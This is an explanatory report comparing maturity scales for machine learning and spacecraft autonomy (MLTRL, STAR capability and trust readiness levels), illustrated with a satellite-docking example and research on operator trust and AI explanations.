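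The conditions in which a component operates can also change while the component stays the same, as happened with facial recognition in March 2020. The level 9 review therefore recurs at regular intervals, and the owners can recommend a switchback if performance has slipped. The CAMS team, for example, has to watch for smoke, unusual cloud patterns and, at its stations in Australia and New Zealand, fireflies that the model mistakes for meteors.

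Lavin and colleagues advise against a switchback to level 2 for a team that starts at level 4 with an off-the-shelf model, because the team never did the level 2 research and may lack the people to do it. Most commercial projects start above the research levels, so many could not repair a fundamental flaw in a model themselves.

### The weakest part

A system's MLTRL is the lowest level of any of its parts, much as NASA rates a system no higher than its least mature new element. At level 8, the CAMS team tried a technique for learning from unlabelled footage, which raised test scores slightly but needed more work. The team sent only that technique back to level 7 and saved it for the next release, so it didn't hold back the rest of the system. If the current release had depended on the technique, the whole system would have dropped to level 7.

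Vasquez and colleagues, who adopt the rule for essential parts, add that a mature pretrained model does not bring its level with it into a new project. (They also take the minimum over dimensions such as data quality and legality.)

The lowest level among a system's parts is only an upper limit on the level of the whole system, because parts that work separately may fail together. Lavin and colleagues describe a recycling app in which a vision model identifies rubbish and the user then responds. The model could get slightly worse with little effect on the user's step, until an uncommon image made the whole app fail. Rating the parts separately would not reveal this problem, but the integration tests at level 7 might.

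### Readiness of the data

Lavin and colleagues ask teams to judge data readiness at level 0 and again at level 4, but they do not provide a scale for it. Lawrence's *Data Readiness Levels* (2017) had already proposed one with three bands, from C up to A.

Band C is about access. At C4, the lowest grade, the data is only hearsay; for example, somebody believes that the sales department keeps a record. At C1, software can load the data and the team has dealt with the legal and ethical limits on its use. Band B is about whether the data accurately records what people think it does. Analysts look for missing values, biased collection and accidents such as a spreadsheet turning gene names into dates. Band A requires a stated task, and A1 data is ready for that task. As with the cleaning robots, the rating depends on the job, so the same customer records might be A1 for predicting who will leave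 and only B1 for predicting who will take up an offer.

Lawrence acknowledged having no quantitative evidence that the bands help, and offered two anecdotes instead. In one, Lawrence planned to bring a catalogue of 3,198 conference papers from C4 to C1 in spare weekend hours. The task took about six working days, even though the data was all electronic and raised no privacy problems. Lawrence had already thought of data readiness levels, but admitted to not having taken them seriously enough.

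Later work has extended the idea. According to *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), data can fall back to band C, in effect a switchback, if analysts find an ethical or privacy problem while plotting it. *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (2025) proposes five levels for large scientific datasets, from raw to fully AI-ready. *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (2026) objects that earlier scales, including Lawrence's, identify the data's state but provide no automatable way to reach the next one.

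### Whether the process improves outcomes

Lavin and colleagues call their process "proven" and "industry-hardened", but they support this with five case accounts, several about systems they had helped to build. The accounts rely on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. Lavin and colleagues suggest, for example, that the CAMS team would probably have overlooked its data problems without the mixed panel. That may be true, but there was no comparison team working without the process.

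CAMS has expanded its camera network sixfold and discovered ten new meteor showers. Automation alone might explain much of this, and the automation project began in 2017, three years before Lavin and Renard's paper. None of the five accounts compares failure rates, delays or costs with and without the process. Lavin and colleagues suggest that organisations could record how long projects spend at each level and where they turn back. This would be a start, but no such figures seem to have been published.

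The need for more care is better documented. Lavin and colleagues cite a survey of 2,122 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19. The survey found no model good enough for clinical use.

Other organisations seem to have adopted the levels more readily than the gates. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Maturity* page draws on Lavin and colleagues' work and groups levels 0 to 9 into five stages, from "Discovery" to "Proven". In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, two reviewers rated published studies on a version of the scale adapted for machine learning, choosing the lower level when in doubt. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, also from 2026, adapts NASA's scale directly, so medical researchers have not settled on one version. The energy company Equinor comes closer to using gates, because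 its *AI Governance* guidance sets minimum governance requirements for developers to meet at each TRL, although it does not mention MLTRL.

According to Vasquez and colleagues, the gates are harder for outsiders to apply because MLTRL assumes access to a project's internal records, which outsiders rarely have. A reviewer of published studies can see what data a team used, but usually not who attended the level 5 meeting or what they objected to. A prospective buyer would have the same difficulty unless the developer shared the project's cards.

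### Compared with the hardware scale

Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) start at 0 rather than 1, so each MLTRL level up to 5 corresponds roughly to the TRL one number higher. In a teaching exercise used by Mayo Clinic Laboratories, the correct answer for a hospital's system is MLTRL 4, which would be about TRL 5.

The TRL and MLTRL scales match closely at the lowest levels, where both go from an idea to a concept to a proof. After that they differ in emphasis. TRL 4 requires components that work in a laboratory, while MLTRL 3 is mostly about sound code. The use of real data at MLTRL 4 corresponds to the relevant environment at TRL 5. TRL 6 requires a prototype demonstration, and MLTRL 5 adds an organisation's decision to turn the work into a product.

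TRL and MLTRL match worst at TRL 7, which requires a prototype working in its operational environment. Vasquez and colleagues pair it with MLTRL 6 and 7, but neither clearly requires live operation. Lavin and colleagues leave shadow testing until level 8, whereas Vasquez and colleagues count it as evidence for level 7 on their own scale, so the same trial could support level 7 on one scale and level 8 on the other. For level 9, NASA requires only a successful mission, while Lavin and colleagues also require monitoring and a way to update the system.

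A more basic difference is that a NASA level records something a team has achieved, while an MLTRL level is a stage of work with a gate at the end. "Level 4" on a card could therefore mean that the component has passed the gate or is still on the way there. The repository's other completed card, for the optimisation algorithm behind the solar panel software, suggests the second meaning. The card is marked level 4, but the team had tested the algorithm only on standard benchmarks and was still exploring possible uses, which would hardly satisfy a level 4 review.

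MLTRL, like the hardware scale, has no separate measure of operator trust. Lavin and colleagues list end-user trust among the obstacles in the neuropathology case and respond with confidence scores, interpretable outputs and a human in the loop. These probably help, but no gate requires the team to find out whether pathologists catch the software's mistakes or ignore its correct warnings. Browne and Bailey would have assessors check whether users understand a system's limits and whether there are procedures for acting on its advice. Under MLTRL, a users' representative on the level 8 panel could approve the product on its test results before most of the people who will depend on it have tried it.

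## The capability scale for space autonomy

Unlike the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, the STAR Levels rate how well a system and its operators work together, starting at the first level. This is probably because the STAR Levels come from agencies whose own staff would have to give the software control of spacecraft.

The scheme grew out of the Space Science and Technology Partnership Forum, which began in 2015 to help US space agencies find research they could share. In 2019 the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, set up a subgroup on trusted autonomy through the forum. The STAR Levels have ten authors, who came from NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the Reconnaissance Office, the Air Force Research Laboratory, and two non-profit research organisations, MITRE and The Aerospace Corporation. One of them,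 Joseph Lyons, is a psychologist who studies trust between people and machines.

Jones and colleagues had already described why the agencies might want such a scale. They found no established metrics for judging systems whose decisions involve chance. They also found that operators adopted new autonomy slowly or not at all, partly because there was no established process for using demonstrations to build trust. Fifteen experts scored the gaps, and the one they most often said money alone would not solve was slow adoption.

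The same study gives a good reason to rate trust separately. Jones and colleagues asked specialists how much work they would give machines in 2035 at first deployment, in routine operation, and in an emergency. The technology was assumed to be equally mature in all three cases, yet the specialists expected less automation at first deployment than in an emergency. Jones and colleagues attributed the differences to trust. A readiness level would have been the same in each case, so it could not have predicted how much authority people would delegate.

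Hobbs and colleagues plotted capability and trust on perpendicular axes. High trust in a system with low capability invites over-confidence, and low trust in a highly capable system leads to under-confidence. The trust axis runs from a designer who accepts the concept to a whole community of operators who accept the system. The paper labels the capability levels "STAR Level 1" to "STAR Level 9", so a quoted STAR Level usually refers to capability alone.

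### Four aspects at nine levels

Each capability level has criteria for four aspects of maturity. Assurance is how far the team has shown that the autonomy performs correctly. Context covers the role the autonomy will play and how fully the team has embedded it in its intended surroundings. Implementation is the state of the code, and operations is the state of the working relationship between the autonomy and its operators.

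| Level | Assurance | Context | Implementation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some thought about risks and limitations | An opportunity to use autonomy | A general or mathematical proposal; no code | An idea of what authority a user might delegate |
| 2 | Performance measures and safety concerns | First simulations, with simplified models or clean data | Research code, for researchers only | A record of users' concerns |
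| 3 | Basic operation of the algorithms | Low-fidelity simulation of core functions | Maturing algorithms; early software prototypes | Walk-throughs of the interfaces, leading to requirements |
| 4 | A few scenarios, enough to characterise reliability, safety and ethical use | A simulation environment that does not run in real time | Prototype code for all algorithms | Interfaces within the prototype |
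| 5 | Real-time proof of concept with highly realistic inputs | Firm figures for computing performance, memory and data rates | Complete prototypes of all algorithms | An interface that gives operators insight into the system's decisions |
| 6 | Full compliance with qualification criteria, on normal and abnormal inputs | Real-time operation on relevant computing hardware | Compliance with all flight-software standards | Operators who can follow test results live and comment on them |
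| 7 | Tests of specific use cases, perhaps with run time assurance | A prototype system in the environment of use, or a close imitation | Maturing algorithms; early software prototypes | A prototype interface; a mixed team of specialists; figures for the risks; a data strategy |
| 8 | Success in all formal tests, including stress tests | The system that will actually use the autonomy | Finished algorithms and interfaces | Tests showing that operations teams can understand and direct it |
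| 9 | Successful operations in multiple programmes | Continuous monitoring for anomalies | Possibly run time assurance | An interface that meets operators' needs in normal and abnormal conditions |

(Run time assurance is a separate monitor that checks each command and blocks or changes unsafe ones.)

The operations column differs most from the hardware scale. NASA's software descriptions don't cover whether operators can follow what the software is doing. On the capability axis, operators' concerns matter from level 2, and by level 5 operators need enough insight to confirm that the system is behaving safely.

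### Learning to dock

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company that wants to service satellites. Its chaser spacecraft must approach and dock with a target. Neil Armstrong did this by hand in Gemini 8 in 1966, and two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft did it automatically a year later, so engineers know the task well. The company's approach is new because it uses a neural network and reinforcement learning.

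At level 1, the company has only the concept, some design alternatives and a list of risks. It expects the network to suggest courses of action for an operator to choose from.

At level 2 it trains a first network on the simplest useful model, in which the chaser is a point with mass but no shape. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations describe the chaser's motion as seen from the target:

x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′ + Fx/m

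y″ = −2nx′ + Fy/m

z″ = −n²z + Fz/m

Here x is the chaser's height above the target, y its distance ahead along the orbit and z its distance to the side. F is thrust, m is the chaser's mass, n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, and each prime stands for a rate of change. Unlike a car, a chaser that thrusts towards a target ahead of it eventually drops further behind. The thrust makes y′ positive, which makes x grow, so the chaser climbs. Climbing makes y″ negative, so the chaser slows down and falls back.

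A network can learn to steer a chaser to a docking port by trial and error in simulation, and the company scores it on fuel and time. But the simulation assumes a circular orbit and a chaser close to the target, and ignores air drag. It also treats the chaser as a point with no orientation, so it can't show whether the chaser would reach the port misaligned.

At level 3, the model includes rotation. The company has recognised that the network's behaviour needs limits, so it compares prototypes of run time assurance. Operators say which settings they want to adjust. At level 4, the simulation is a detailed digital copy of the two spacecraft, including the forces when they touch. Operators watch demonstrations and say what telemetry they would need before accepting an approach as safe.

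### From simulation to real time

To reach level 5, the company runs the network on a processor like the one that will fly and tests it with a ground-based stand-in for the spacecraft, such as a robot floating on a cushion of air. The earlier simulation could pause while the network computed a command, but the robot keeps moving, so a command that takes too long will be based on an outdated position.

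*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), published four years after the STAR Levels, describes a real project with a timing fault of this sort. The project used a neural network to steer a small satellite's sensor towards a chosen direction while keeping it away from the Sun. After thousands of tests in a simple simulation, the team ran the network ten times on the spacecraft's processor and found that it was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. The same phase of testing exposed an error in how the software calculated those commands.

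The level 5 criteria also accept playbacks of data from earlier missions as realistic input, which is a weakness when the system being tested is a controller. A playback is a fair test for software that only interprets images, but a controller's decisions have no effect on the recording. A docking network could order a disastrous burn and then receive the next image from an earlier mission's successful approach. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues themselves raise this objection to traditional spacecraft testing, and insist on a closed loop, in which each decision changes what the network receives next. A strict assessor would probably also require a closed loop at level 5.

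### From the bench to orbit

By level 6, the company has chosen a spacecraft and installed the software on that spacecraft's hardware. Level 7 requires a prototype to operate where it will be used, or somewhere very similar, so to test docking, the company launches the spacecraft.

This is the hardest step to arrange. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which operators do not trust the system because it has had too little testing, and so won't allow much testing. The docking example gets round this by using a target that exists only in a computer on the ground. The real chaser manoeuvres in orbit with its own thrusters and sensors, but it cannot collide with the simulated target.

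The arrangement is clever, but it does not test some of what the company most needs to know. There is no contact, so the model of the docking forces remains unchecked. If the network steers by camera, it must also be given artificial images of the target, so its response to shadows on a real docking port remains unknown.

At level 8, two real spacecraft go through approach, close-range operations and docking one phase at a time. In each phase, the chaser plans its actions, and the operators must approve them before it carries them out. After a successful docking, the operators undock the chaser, move it away and repeat the exercise from another angle or with the Sun in a different position. These repetitions begin to cover the intermediate conditions in which a network may fail, although the example doesn't specify the number of dockings.

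At level 1, the plan was for the network to offer suggestions, but by level 8 it flies each phase once it has permission. The criteria mention delegated authority only at level 1. A rating for a network that advises should not carry over to one that acts, so an assessor would have to record the network's authority alongside its level.

To reach level 9, the network must have worked in service on multiple programmes, with continuous monitoring for anomalies, and the company must have shown that its run time assurance consistently keeps the spacecraft safe.

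### Levels 6 and 9 beside their hardware counterparts

Level 6 on Hobbs and colleagues' scale differs considerably from level 6 on the hardware scale, but the two are easy to confuse because the scales use the same numbers.

NASA describes TRL 6 software as a partially integrated prototype with limited documentation. Its software descriptions include complete verification and validation, and use the phrase "flight qualified", only at TRL 8. Capability level 6 already requires the code and interfaces to meet their qualification criteria and every flight-software standard. In terms of the state of the code alone, capability level 6 is closer to TRL 8 than to TRL 6.

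However, capability level 6 may have easier test conditions than TRL 6. It requires real-time operation on relevant computing hardware, such as a flat sat (a spacecraft's electronics laid out on a bench), whereas TRL 6 requires a prototype to work in a relevant environment. A prototype that meets this requirement but has untidy code could therefore be at TRL 6 and capability level 5. Clean code tested only in a laboratory could be at capability level 6 and TRL 5.

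This is awkward for NASA projects, which should map other measures back to TRLs. Copying the number across would mislead people, so mapping each aspect separately would be safer.

The capability scale is stricter at level 9, where NASA requires one successful mission but Hobbs and colleagues require multiple programmes. Terrain-relative navigation reached TRL 9 with a single landing on Mars in 2021, which would not have been enough for capability level 9. AEGIS, software that Mars rovers use to choose targets for their instruments, is more likely to qualify because it has been used on three rover missions.

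The stricter rule makes sense for learned components, because a second programme brings new cameras, orbits and operators. But the paper does not define "programme". Two identical satellites under separate contracts might count as two programmes but provide little more evidence than one.

### How far real controllers have climbed

Most research on learned spacecraft control has stayed in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers and sorts each by its main form of testing.

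| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |
| Simulation with many random variations or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Spacecraft hardware in a closed loop | 5 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
| Orbit | 3 |

Lu and colleagues warn that these categories do not rank maturity. Still, the first three rows hold 189 of the papers, and few of those would get past capability level 4, since level 5 requires highly realistic inputs in real time. The three papers on flights cover only two separate demonstrations. In one, a learned controller pointed the small satellite InnoCube to within one degree on each axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's ordinary controller managed this in three of seven. The review did not count at least one other flight, that of the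 Sun-avoiding satellite. That satellite's network came from research under the Air Force's STARS programme, which *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes as a three-year effort to develop learned control of several satellites at once. Despite its similar name to the STAR Levels, the programme builds systems and does not rate them.

The other flight in the review is the most similar to the docking example. On 27 May 2025, a team at the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned controller to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that moves around inside the International Space Station using electric fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team trained the controller in simulation, varying the goal position and, in some experiments, the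 robot's mass. They then tested it in NASA's Astrobee simulator and on a granite table, where an identical robot could slide and turn but not rise or tip.

In about seven minutes on the station, the robot made eight manoeuvres, including two attempts to dock. The first attempt failed when the robot's position error grew beyond the set limits and the software switched back to the ordinary controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause of the failure, though they suspect the robot had misjudged its position.

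The capability level of this flight is hard to judge. Level 7 seems fair for the context aspect, because the robot flew in the place where it normally works. Assurance looks more like level 5, since level 6 requires full compliance with qualification criteria and the team leaves verifiable safety guarantees to future research. Hobbs and colleagues give no rule for combining the four aspects. Taking the lowest, as NASA does with the parts of a system, would give level 5 and hide that the controller had flown. Reporting all four levels would be more informative.

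### Loose ends in the definitions

The implementation criterion at level 7 repeats the one at level 3 word for word: "Algorithms are maturing and early prototypes of their software implementation have been coded." The repetition is very unlikely to be deliberate, because level 7 comes just before launch, after the team has completed its prototypes at level 5 and met flight-software standards at level 6. An assessor should presumably carry the level 6 criterion forward, but the published text doesn't include this instruction.

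Levels 4 and 5 are also hard to tell apart by implementation. At level 4 the team has coded all algorithms "in prototype form", and at level 5 it has completed prototypes of all of them. The level 8 definition requires finished interfaces, but the docking company in the example is still adjusting its interface to satisfy the operators.

A more serious omission is that no criterion before level 7 covers training data. Level 7 requires a strategy for obtaining, managing and securing data, in wording close to the paper's own summary of level 7 in Lavin and colleagues' machine learning scale. This requirement comes very late for the docking network, which began training at level 2 and learned entirely from simulated approaches.

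Hobbs and colleagues also left out the switchback, although they include it in their summary of the machine learning scale. They keep the monitoring in their level 9, and even mention systems that go on adapting after deployment, but they don't require a return to an earlier level when the monitoring finds a problem or the network changes. A changed network could therefore keep the rating given to an earlier version.

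Few of the criteria contain a number. Level 4 calls for a "relatively small" but sufficient number of scenarios, level 5 for "highly realistic" inputs, and level 8 for stress tests that cover "plausible" abnormal situations. Before its flight, the Sun-avoiding network had eight runs with the satellite's control hardware in the loop, but an assessor could not determine from the level 6 criteria whether eight was enough. NASA's levels have no universal thresholds either, but they require each team to match its own predictions. The capability scale requires performance measures at level 2, but no later level explicitly requires a team to predict its results and then match them.

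Hobbs and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They call the definitions "a starting point" for discussion and ask for reports of attempts to use them, "whether successful or problematic". Hobbs's later framework uses ordinary TRLs to describe its progress from simulation to orbit.

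## The trust scale: from the designer's judgement to operator acceptance

A docking network can pass every formal test and still go unused, because operators decide when to switch it on. Hobbs and colleagues therefore rate acceptance separately, on nine trust readiness levels (TrRLs). Each level is a judgement that a particular kind of person has made about how the system performs, and doesn't depend on the state of the code or the hardware.

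| Level | Who judges | Setting or conditions | Judgement of the system's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | Concept only | Acceptable |
| 2 | Designer | The task | Understandable |
| 3 | Tester | The task | Acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | Tester | Several task conditions, including some that could cause errors | Acceptable and understandable |
| 5 | Operator | Simulated environment | Acceptable and understandable |
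| 6 | Operator | Relevant environment | Acceptable and understandable |
| 7 | Operator | Operational environment | Acceptable and understandable |
| 8 | Operator | Several task conditions, including some known to cause errors | Acceptable and understandable |
| 9 | Community of operators | Several task conditions | "Universally accepted and understood" |

The judgement of whether to trust the system passes from its designers to its operators. A designer whose system fails may face a backlash from managers and operators, but the operator is accountable for the mission itself. Trust here means a willingness to be vulnerable, so approval from the operator, whose mission is at stake, is better evidence of trust than approval from the designer. Hobbs and colleagues still want designers to consult operators from the start.

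From level 5 to level 7, the operator remains the judge while the setting becomes more realistic, much as it does on the hardware scale. At level 4, the tester sees the system under conditions that cause errors, but the operator does not until level 8. An operator could therefore accept the docking network in orbit, at level 7, without having seen it under those conditions.

In the docking example, the network reaches trust level 2 when it performs in simulation as the designer expected. At level 5, an operator finds its performance acceptable on a ground-based stand-in for the spacecraft. By level 9, operators universally accept the network and request it for a range of docking conditions. These requests are useful because an assessor can count them, but the definition does not include them.

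The example also leaves out the word "understandable" at all nine levels. This matters most at level 2, where understandability is the whole criterion. A designer may expect the network to dock within its fuel budget because it did so in the last thousand runs, without being able to trace why it fired a particular thruster. A trained network is the kind of system most likely to behave as expected without anyone understanding it. The omission may just be for brevity, but an assessor who followed the example would not check whether the behaviour is understandable, which is the harder half of the test.

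### Why performance and understandability

The two criteria come from several decades of research on why people rely on machines. Lee and See reviewed much of it in *Trust in automation* (2004). In one of their cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them.

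Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect it. Operators may have no time to engage automation they trust, or be too busy to work without automation they doubt. Those who have little trust in the machine and think they can do the job well by hand tend to do it by hand. A log of how often operators switch a system on is therefore an imperfect measure of whether they trust it.

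Lee and See group the bases of people's trust in automation under performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence, the three grounds for trust between people in an influential account by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Integrity here means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

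The trust readiness levels keep performance, turn process into understandability, and have no criterion for purpose. There is a decent case for this choice. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues reviewed 128 works on trustworthy autonomous systems in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* and arrived at a similar pair of criteria. These are the ability to do the job and "assessability", which means that people can check the system's behaviour and justify their confidence in it. They argue that benevolence and integrity don't carry over directly, because a machine cannot intend good or be honest as a person can. They also concede that metrics for assessability are less standardised than metrics for ability, which suggests that understandability will be harder to apply than performance.

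Research supports the place of performance on the trust scale. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes an error. In field studies of pilots and automatic safety systems, trust depended heavily on whether the system avoided needless interventions. One pilot thought pilots would probably turn the system off after a single mistake, and others had deactivated critical warnings because of frequent false alarms.

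Understandability matters partly because it affects how operators respond to errors. In experiments that Lee and See describe, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people were willing to use faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. An operator who has seen the docking network fail at a particular sun angle can plan to take over at that angle. This is also the best argument for including error conditions in the scale, perhaps earlier than level 8. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if people can work out when to rely on it.

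In a later survey, which Hobbs and colleagues also use, Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three kinds. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system, which is a reason to move the operator through increasingly realistic settings. Situational trust varies with workload and surroundings, so testing under one set of conditions is not enough. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It varies between people, so one operator's approval may reflect that operator's disposition as much as the system's quality.

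A sceptical operator may not be the safest judge, because a suspicious temperament does not guarantee good monitoring. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a measure of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while the others detected 19%.

### Accepting the system and giving it authority

In *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) studied MACHINA, a US Space Force system that schedules a network of telescopes. They interviewed a small group of its testers and future operators, and adapted Mayer's three grounds for trust to suit software. For example, they redefined benevolence as whether the person and the software share the same picture of the situation.

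They then added a fourth ground, task assignment, for jobs that people will not let a system do without human approval. The operators wanted MACHINA to work out the schedule, but insisted on setting the priorities themselves. They might know about a political event or a change in a commander's intentions that the software did not, so even a record of excellent schedules would not have persuaded them to let it set priorities.

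The trust scale, like the capability scale, does not make this distinction. Its definitions concern whether the system's *performance* is acceptable, so the docking network could reach trust level 7 even if the operator would accept it only as an adviser.

### How many operators, and how willing

Hobbs and colleagues are inconsistent about when operators have to take part. Their definition of level 5 requires an operator to find the system acceptable and understandable in simulation. But in their commentary on the scale they write that "direct evaluation with operators is needed to move beyond a TrRL of 5", which suggests that a system could reach level 5 without it. If no operator has tried a system, one assessor could reasonably give it a 4 and another a 5. The definition should probably prevail, since in the example an operator judges the docking network as part of level 5.

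The definitions of levels 5 to 8 refer to "an operator", so one enthusiastic operator would be enough. Level 9 requires universal acceptance, but Hobbs and colleagues don't define the community that must accept the system, which might be one control room or every agency that flies spacecraft. They also don't provide a questionnaire, a minimum share of operators or a period over which acceptance must last. Read literally, the definition means that a single objector could keep a system at level 8 indefinitely. On a looser reading, the programme has to decide what counts as universal.

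Some objections will have little to do with the quality of the system. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who worked in or with UK defence and security. One said that many aircrew want to fly the aircraft themselves rather than have a machine do it.

The same interviews show that acceptance can come too easily. Less senior staff, particularly in land forces, leaned towards complete trust in the systems they were given, while pilots and others with more control over their work wanted to rely on their own skills first. One interviewee, describing the chain of command, said, "I trust something because I'm told to." Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this is. But if orders can produce acceptance, a commander could quickly bring a whole unit to something like level 9.

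*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a condition for calibrated trust from the automation literature: the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. This would exclude a unit that accepts a good system under orders, whose attitude is right only by luck because it would have accepted a bad system just as readily.

Designers can misjudge their own systems too. One of Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's interviewees, a software engineer who works with underwater vehicles, admitted to treating the vehicles like sheepdogs and expecting some basic intuition from them, despite knowing how they were programmed.

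A long run of success creates a different risk. Lee and See describe experiments in which people monitoring highly reliable automation while doing other tasks missed many of its failures. Experienced pilots also missed failures. When monitoring was the only task, people caught almost every failure. Operators who have accepted the docking network for years may therefore be the least likely to notice when it fails, especially if each is supervising a dozen spacecraft.

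### What explanations do to people's judgement

Designers usually try to make a system more understandable by having it explain its recommendations. They hope that operators who can see the reasons will follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. Recent experiments, mostly on tasks far removed from spacecraft, give mixed support for this.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people puzzles with one panel missing from a grid of shapes. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. People could change their answer at each stage.

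The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

In two larger experiments, Cohen and colleagues used questions chosen so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. They measured how often people accepted the AI's correct answers and how often people replaced a wrong answer with the right one. In the first experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 solved more shape puzzles. Those who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence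 that explanations did harm.

The other experiment gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and here written explanations did much better.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
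| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. The explanations may have helped because people can check a verbal argument against the wording of a question. A written explanation of a grid of shapes gives them less to check, and an approach path through space is arguably more like the grid than the verbal question. Even the best group accepted more than half of the AI's errors.

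The effect also depends on who reads the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their own answer for the AI's. Among people who read a written explanation, those with no experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Experienced people were better at telling the difference, switching 36.9% of the time when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. But when shown bar charts, the experienced group switched more often to wrong answers (59.0%) than to right ones (53.0%). This supports the decision to have testers and operators judge understandability separately, because an explanation that works for one group may mislead the other.

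The content of an explanation also matters. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and computers answering questions together and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that explanations showing where human and machine reasoning differed could help.

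According to that review, people struggle to distinguish understanding an explanation from merely having read a fluent one. This is a problem for the trust scale because an operator could sincerely report that the docking network was understandable and be mistaken. Asking the operator to predict the network's next manoeuvre would be a better test than asking for an opinion.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and calls the assumption that explanations can calibrate trust false. It cites evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and recommends making users look for reasons the advice might be wrong. The LSAT results suggest that this claim is too sweeping, though designers would be unwise to rely on explanations without testing them on their intended users.

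### Warnings and experience

Telling people about a system's weaknesses may work better than explaining its answers. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK assess an AI's judgements of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a heat map and scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of that prediction. Different groups were briefed differently beforehand, and one group learned that slightly blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the prediction.

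This was the only briefing that reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and it did so for only some of the performance measures. The set of lesions people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in this match, while the briefings added about 3%.

Ventura and colleagues' result supports the trust scale's emphasis on having operators observe the system in many conditions. But they found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, so brief exposure may not be enough, and the scale sets no minimum amount. Professional operators who train for months might well learn more than members of the public did in half an hour.

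The participants also barely distinguished between trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Correlations between their ratings of the three ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. An assessor who asks operators whether a system is acceptable and whether it is understandable may likewise get the same answer to both questions.

### Plotting trust against capability

Hobbs and colleagues can answer the worry about mistaken acceptance because they rate trust alongside capability, never as a substitute for it. Mistaken acceptance should appear on their diagram as overconfidence (high trust with low capability), which calls for more development and testing before anyone relies on the system. If the diagram shows underconfidence, the developers should find out why operators don't trust the system.

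Lee and See use a similar diagram to plot a person's trust against what the automation can do. A diagonal line marks calibrated trust, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They also consider resolution, or how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the docking network succeeds in 99% of approaches in full sun and 71% in partial shadow. An operator who expects an 85% success rate in both is right on average if the two conditions are equally common. But the operator will use the network too little in the sun and too much in shadow, an error that a single trust level cannot show.

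The STAR diagram is harder to read than Lee and See's because its capability axis measures how far development and testing have progressed. A network at capability level 4 might be excellent, but nobody has the evidence yet. Readers also can't rely on a diagonal, because nothing in the definitions establishes that trust level 5 is the right amount of trust for capability level 5.

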